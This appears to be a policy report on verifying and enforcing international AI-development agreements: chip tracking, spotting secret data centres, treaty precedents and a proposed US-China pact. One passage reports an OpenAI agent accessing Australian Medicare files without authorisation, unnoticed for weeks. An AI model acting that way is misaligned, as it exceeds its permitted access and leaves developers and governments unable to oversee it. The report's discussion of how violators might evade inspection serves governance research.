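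Inspectors could start counting declared chips immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Chips could also report their own locations, which would require fewer visits. But the secret digital key in each chip would have to be secure, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

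A million missing chips would be dangerous only if somebody could run enough of them together in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can still detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts, unless the owners hide them. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have big cooling towers or water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a small building, whereas the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a hospital's or a hotel's.

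The last column of this table applies MIRI's figures for H100s to its proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Can outsiders find the site? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very unlikely; it fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Probably, though hiding it may be possible | 3 hours |

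A secret site with 10,000 chips could therefore break the limit in little more than a day. No government could notice such a run, confirm it and respond before it finished. The other members must either detect violations earlier, while the violator is collecting chips or building the site, or accept that they will discover some only afterwards. Training a model that is well ahead of the best existing ones would take longer than breaking a low limit, which would give the other members more time to detect the run and respond.

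Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on one open-source study. Intelligence agencies may detect sites better than the study did, but a determined state may hide a site better than the owners in the sample, who weren't trying to hide theirs.

**Training compute.** Scher and Thiergart propose that owners of known chips record what the chips have done, and that a verifier repeat some of the work to check the records. If the records account for enough of the chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden training run. The verifier would need to repeat the work on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult.

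Baker and colleagues describe six fairly independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three human layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Violators could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be against a project with a small, loyal staff. Three independent methods that each caught 30 per cent of violations would together catch 66 per cent, but a small, disciplined team might defeat all three human layers at once.

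The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that data centres could add quickly to their existing hardware, though it is a working paper that invites other researchers to challenge its approach.

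Until such methods work, inspectors can watch a data centre continuously, and its operator can switch off the chips if the inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. This crude alternative needs very little new technology, but it would be expensive and would interrupt legitimate work.

**Model evaluations.** Testing is useful only if the developer hands over the right model. Secure processing areas on Nvidia's chips might eventually prove that the tested model is the same as the deployed one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. The tests are also unreliable, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods concludes that AI capabilities are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluations may be more useful as an alarm, because inspectors have a reason to look for secret research if a new model is much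 better than its declared training should have made it.

The research limits in MIRI's draft would be harder to monitor than its compute limits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large computing projects need chips and buildings, while algorithms and data leave much less physical trace. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

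There are some reasons for optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need larger, more visible clusters to find out which are worth using. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the best models, and a legal ban would discourage many of them. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce effort on such research to 1–10 per cent of its former level.

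Of the 28 methods Scher lists, whistleblowing and intelligence work are the most promising for finding secret projects. Both become less useful if AI systems take over the research, because these systems don't talk to journalists or defect, and anyone with the chips can copy them.

### From violation to response

Delays can be long even when nobody is trying to cheat. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI therefore took between six and eleven weeks to discover what its own software had done, and the government found out between ten days and six weeks after that.

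The case is weak evidence about how long a large secret training run could last, because no treaty was involved and a few opened files are much harder to notice than months of work by thousands of chips. It is stronger evidence about rules that govern what AI systems do, because other states would normally depend on the developer to discover a violation first. A treaty could require developers to report within a day of discovery, but in this case that would have shortened the twelve-week delay by at most about six weeks.

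An 84-day delay can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the number of chips running in secret and the hazard. At MIRI's rate, 1,000 H100s would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and 10,000 would perform about 7 × 10²⁵. If a time unit in Fudenberg and Koh's model were a year, the delay would be 0.23 units. In the illustration above, that is short enough for the agreement to be stable at a hazard of 0.8 but too long at 0.7.

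The delay continues after discovery, because governments have to establish whether a rival state, a company or a malfunctioning system was responsible, and then agree on what to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the other firm responds as soon as it sees the violation, so an estimate of the real delay should include the time governments spend deliberating.

Governments could save time by reacting to weaker evidence, but they would then react to more false alarms. If monitoring has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false alarm each month, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one within five years. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects cheating. If states really behaved that way, a false alarm could start the race that verification was supposed to prevent. They therefore need time to investigate, and that time counts toward the delay the agreement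 can tolerate.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusing to cooperate with inspectors a violation in itself. This would shorten some investigations, because other members would not have to prove what the refusing party was doing. In nuclear non-proliferation, states can similarly presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has something to hide.

Trust may not return even after an investigation. Aarne and Petrie observe that finding one secret data centre makes people wonder how many others there are. They suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while.

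### The risk of exposing secrets

Inspectors who can find out what a chip is computing might also find out how a rival's best model works, or steal it. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement risks leaking sensitive information. This risk could keep states from joining and make an agreement less stable. If the leading state expected leaks to reduce the value it gets from cooperation by a tenth, the highest *p* at which Aarne and Petrie's main example holds would fall from 0.74 to 0.67.

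One reply is that inspectors don't always need to see anything valuable. They can count chips and install cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal connections but only slow external ones. The slow connections would be enough to send out a model's answers, but not for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

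If verification requires examining code, an AI could review it and report only whether it complies, as Scher proposes. Both sides would have to trust that the AI was competent, that nobody had tampered with it and that the developer had shown it everything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a jointly verified data centre where such checks could run without revealing their inputs.

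Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer might prove how it trained a model while keeping the model secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers have built prototypes, but that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving what it answered. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some of the existing methods work only for tiny models.

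States may also suspect each other of hiding flaws in the verification equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every check could pass through two processors, one built by each side, and that the chip would lock itself if the processors disagreed. Each side could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would want the casing to be hard to open. The two sides would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If 1,000 devices had been altered, this would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting the tampering, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 had been.

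The verification methods that protect secrets best are mostly the least ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so states could reach an agreement soon if they accepted more intrusive inspections. Waiting for better technology would protect their secrets, but the race would continue meanwhile, and improved algorithms would make it possible to break an agreement with smaller, less visible sites. Better protection for secrets also would not help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

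## How real and proposed agreements hold their members

Among the best-known environmental and arms-control treaties, those that lasted did so mainly because staying out was expensive, or because each member could see what the others were doing and respond. None of the best-known treaties works through fear of a known catastrophe threshold, though one might expect to find one that does if such fear can hold a treaty together.

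The table compares four of these agreements. Most of the exit terms and later history come from Finke, who surveyed past treaties to find out how an AI agreement might end.

| Agreement | Obligation | Means of enforcement | Exit clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Members may not trade in these chemicals with outsiders | One year's notice, after four years | 197 states ratified it and none has left |
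| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Keep warming well below 2°C, through pledges that each country sets for itself | Public reporting, with no penalties | One year's notice, after three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limit the size and guns of warships | Each navy could resume building | Two years' notice, ending the treaty for everyone, but not before the end of 1936 | Several members broke it, and Japan gave notice |
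| New START, 2010 | Keep to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads | Inspections, satellites and the other side's ability to build more | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten a state's supreme interests | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

### Trade restrictions and a temperature target

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to being self-enforcing. Countries that stay out can't trade the restricted chemicals with members. Suppose, using invented numbers, that phasing out the chemicals costs a country 10 and losing its trade with each member costs it 1. The country will stay out while there are fewer than 10 members and join once there are more, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. The treaty's threshold is therefore a number of members rather than a level of damage to the ozone layer. The threat to refuse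 trade is also believable, because members whose own firms make the chemicals or substitutes lose little by carrying it out.

The Paris Agreement sets a figure for the damage itself, 2°C of warming, but that is a goal for the whole world. No single country's pledge decides whether the world meets it, and nobody expects the climate to tip at exactly that temperature. Most members did not even submit their latest pledges on time. These were due in February 2025, and by that September only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one.

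No country has left the Montreal Protocol, while the United States has twice given notice to leave the Paris Agreement. The two exit clauses are nearly identical, so they can't explain the difference. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a more likely reason, though not the only one, since replacing a family of chemicals is also far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

### Limits that rivals could count

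New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and inspectors could check the count, but one warhead over the limit would not have caused a catastrophe. Each side kept to the limit because the other could see a violation and respond.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspections under New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, broke down. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, the US State Department reported it for non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later. President Putin mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine, which was unrelated to warhead numbers. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits, although neither could now confirm that the other was doing so. Countries can therefore keep promising restraint after inspections stop, when neither is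 eager for a new arms race.

Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty even though one member's notice ended the treaty for all. The theorists expect such a rule to keep members in, but the prospect of a naval race does not deter a state that wants to build more ships.

A treaty can also fail without anyone leaving. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of inspections. No state has withdrawn from it, but the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons as a member until defectors exposed the program. A state that can cheat undetected has little reason to withdraw, and that would also be true under an AI agreement that inspectors could not check.

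### How an AI agreement might end

Finke's survey covers eight treaties, four on nuclear weapons or missile defence and the rest on warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for states that want to leave early.

Outsiders can give a member a reason to leave. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with only the Soviet Union, but when it withdrew in 2002, President Bush said the treaty hindered defence against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

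Finke then grades seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute by how accurately each tracks the danger, how easily states can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether it has worked before. Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, rates high for accuracy, but it has little precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedent, but is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. These grades are one researcher's judgement about a small, hand-picked sample, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

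Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and if the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the models where rivals respond to each other, a state holds back because it would lose years of its rival's restraint if it cheated. A known end date weakens that incentive as it approaches, because with three months left the state has very little future restraint to lose. Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare for faster development.

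A member could also leave at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. If an outsider started building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period.

This protects members from outsiders, but it makes them less safe from each other, because a state that wants to race has to wait only four months. Under MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, a departing state would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could be used for superintelligence. If it raced afterwards, the other members could still act against it. This makes leaving much less attractive, but it depends on the departing state's cooperation, and a state determined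 to race might refuse.

### Sharing technology with a rival

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes a pact between two states in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research in return. The pact needs neither a coalition nor a known threshold.

In the model, each state chooses in every round whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gets a benefit in every later round and the loser takes a loss. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

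Under the pact:

1. Only the leader does research.
2. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both return to racing for good.

The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

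Sharing technology would work better than paying money. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap between them would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 a round. When the leader shares an older discovery, it loses half that value, 0.45, in every later round because the states split the benefit. If the laggard did research, each state would lose an average of 0.25 a round to the laggard's accidents. The difference between winning and losing is 5 a round. With these numbers, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to do research and try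 to win. If it is three or more ahead, the leader sees too little danger of losing to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing. If discoveries are worth less, a laggard far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal, and if they are worth too much, no gap is suitable. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, but nobody knows how many discoveries in the theoretical model that lag represents.

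The pact can survive imperfect monitoring, since a little cheating by the laggard may not worry the leader enough to end the agreement. Stafford and Trager point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty's benefits explain only part of this restraint, because alliances with nuclear powers also contributed.

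The pact is seriously limited as a way to avoid a catastrophe threshold because it stops only the laggard, while the leader continues all the way to transformative AI. The model includes accidents during development but not a shared catastrophe once transformative AI is built. If the leader could not control what it built, the laggard would suffer the disaster despite having given up its own research.

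### Chips, sanctions and sabotage

Denying chips to a state works even if that state does not fear a catastrophe. It is also easier to organise than most sanctions, because so few firms supply the industry. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, could block a new chip industry even if other countries were willing to help build it.

But the seller gives up income and may not want to keep doing so. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models have overtaken them. Denial also gives a large country a reason to make its own chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they may buy under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's effort to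 build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

A ban on importing AI services should be easier to sustain than a ban on exporting chips. MIRI suggests that members refuse to buy AI services from countries outside the agreement. The members' own AI companies would welcome this because it removes competitors, whereas chip makers would lobby against an export ban because they would lose customers. The import ban is also the AI measure most like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

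Sanctions depend on the countries behind them staying united. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency can't punish anyone itself, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. After several years of sanctions and negotiations, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors still found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying.

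States considering an AI agreement could draw two lessons from this. A government that complies may still lose its reward after an election in another country. The Security Council can punish Iran but not the United States or China, because each can veto its decisions.

A capable state can carry out sabotage without a coalition. MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends on how much the threatening state fears the project and how much it fears retaliation. Suppose a state thinks that a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an attack would have an even chance of stopping it. The attack would remove 5 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would harm the state more than 20 times as much as the retaliation. If the state puts the risk at 1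 per cent, the catastrophe must be more than 200 times as harmful.

A state might also attack a rival's project simply to keep the rival from winning. That motive makes the threat of attack more believable but less useful for an agreement, because a state that expects to be attacked even if it complies has little reason to comply. MIRI also recognises that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a forbidden project.

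### MIRI's agreement between the United States and China

MIRI's draft uses nearly all of these methods. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. Members would limit training compute and some AI research, and would keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

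The draft partly addresses the problem that a small breach of a low limit is almost harmless. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members could therefore punish a training run for exceeding the limits without having to show that it was dangerous. This punishment comes from the coalition rather than from the danger of the run itself, so it deters only if the members are willing to carry it out.

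An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Its decisions would need the consent of both. This reflects the two countries' power, but it could make the agreement hard to apply to either of them. For instance, the council would approve challenge inspections, so each country could block an inspection of itself unless another provision overrides the general rule.

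The same rule affects the compute limits, which have to fall as algorithms improve. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either council member could veto the change. The more permissive of the two states would therefore decide how fast the limits fell.

The coalition could pressure any country except the United States and China with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and then by seizing or disabling hardware. The United States and China would have much less power over each other. Each could use its intelligence services to watch the other and could respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or a race of its own. Their agreement would therefore have to be largely self-enforcing, and would hold only if each preferred mutual restraint to whatever followed a breach.

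A breach could also develop quickly. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets existing chips keep running so that people can keep using today's AI, which leaves both countries able to race. They acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other members a decade or more to react to a breach. The draft is a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, and they concede that there isn't yet the political will for even this version.

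### Countries that stay out

Critics of the draft object that countries outside the agreement could build superintelligence while its members held back. Prospective members might foresee this and refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

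MIRI accepts much of the objection and adds to it. A single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's caution. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and members might secretly move their own research there. Companies in those countries could also undercut competitors that pay to comply, and those competitors would then lobby their governments to stay out too.

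MIRI replies that the coalition can make joining worthwhile. Members would share computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to new chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest, while those who stayed could get funded jobs in safer research. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would try to stop it, by sabotage if necessary.

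This is a good answer for countries that depend on imported chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for a country outside the agreement to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Most countries with many advanced chips also depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

The reply is weaker against progress that needs few chips, because an outsider could improve its algorithms to need less hardware. MIRI expects this to take a country with little computing power many years, but it also warns that governments' task gets harder the longer they wait. The reply also assumes that the coalition already exists. It explains how the United States and China could bring in Brazil or Indonesia, but not what would make China join while the United States is trying to limit China's chips.

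A large coalition can also suffer from free-riding on enforcement. Sanctions and sabotage are a heavy burden on the countries that carry them out, while every country benefits from stopping a dangerous project. Two great powers may be willing to carry most of that burden because they have so much to lose. If only one of them believes in the danger, that country would have to carry most of the burden alone.

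### What governments did in 2026

In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

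Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. News reports through November mention no separate session of the dialogue, so the summit may have taken its place.

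The understanding limits how armies use AI but not how capable AI may become. Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action, how much human involvement is enough, how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen after a violation.

Each country might keep to it anyway, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But speed is an advantage in war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a human who approves every recommendation within a second from one who considers each carefully.

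Nothing from the summit suggests that either country sees the race as a coordination game. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" but also said, "whoever wins SI wins." Bessent argued that the United States must stay ahead because keeping American companies at the frontier is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In treaty theory, a state with these beliefs expects a large first-mover advantage and little benefit from its rival's restraint.

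Washington's actions were consistent with this. On 16 November it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to Head Topics, the rules took effect on the day of the summit, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

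AI companies have been more specific about measurement, since OpenAI's November proposal at least named perplexity, though without a first limit.

The incident channel may be the most useful of the year's agreements, although it limits nobody's development. If an AI system did damage abroad, a prompt warning from the other side could save weeks of investigation and make a mistaken response less likely. But the channel depends on each government choosing to report incidents, and a government that was breaking an agreement would have good reason not to.
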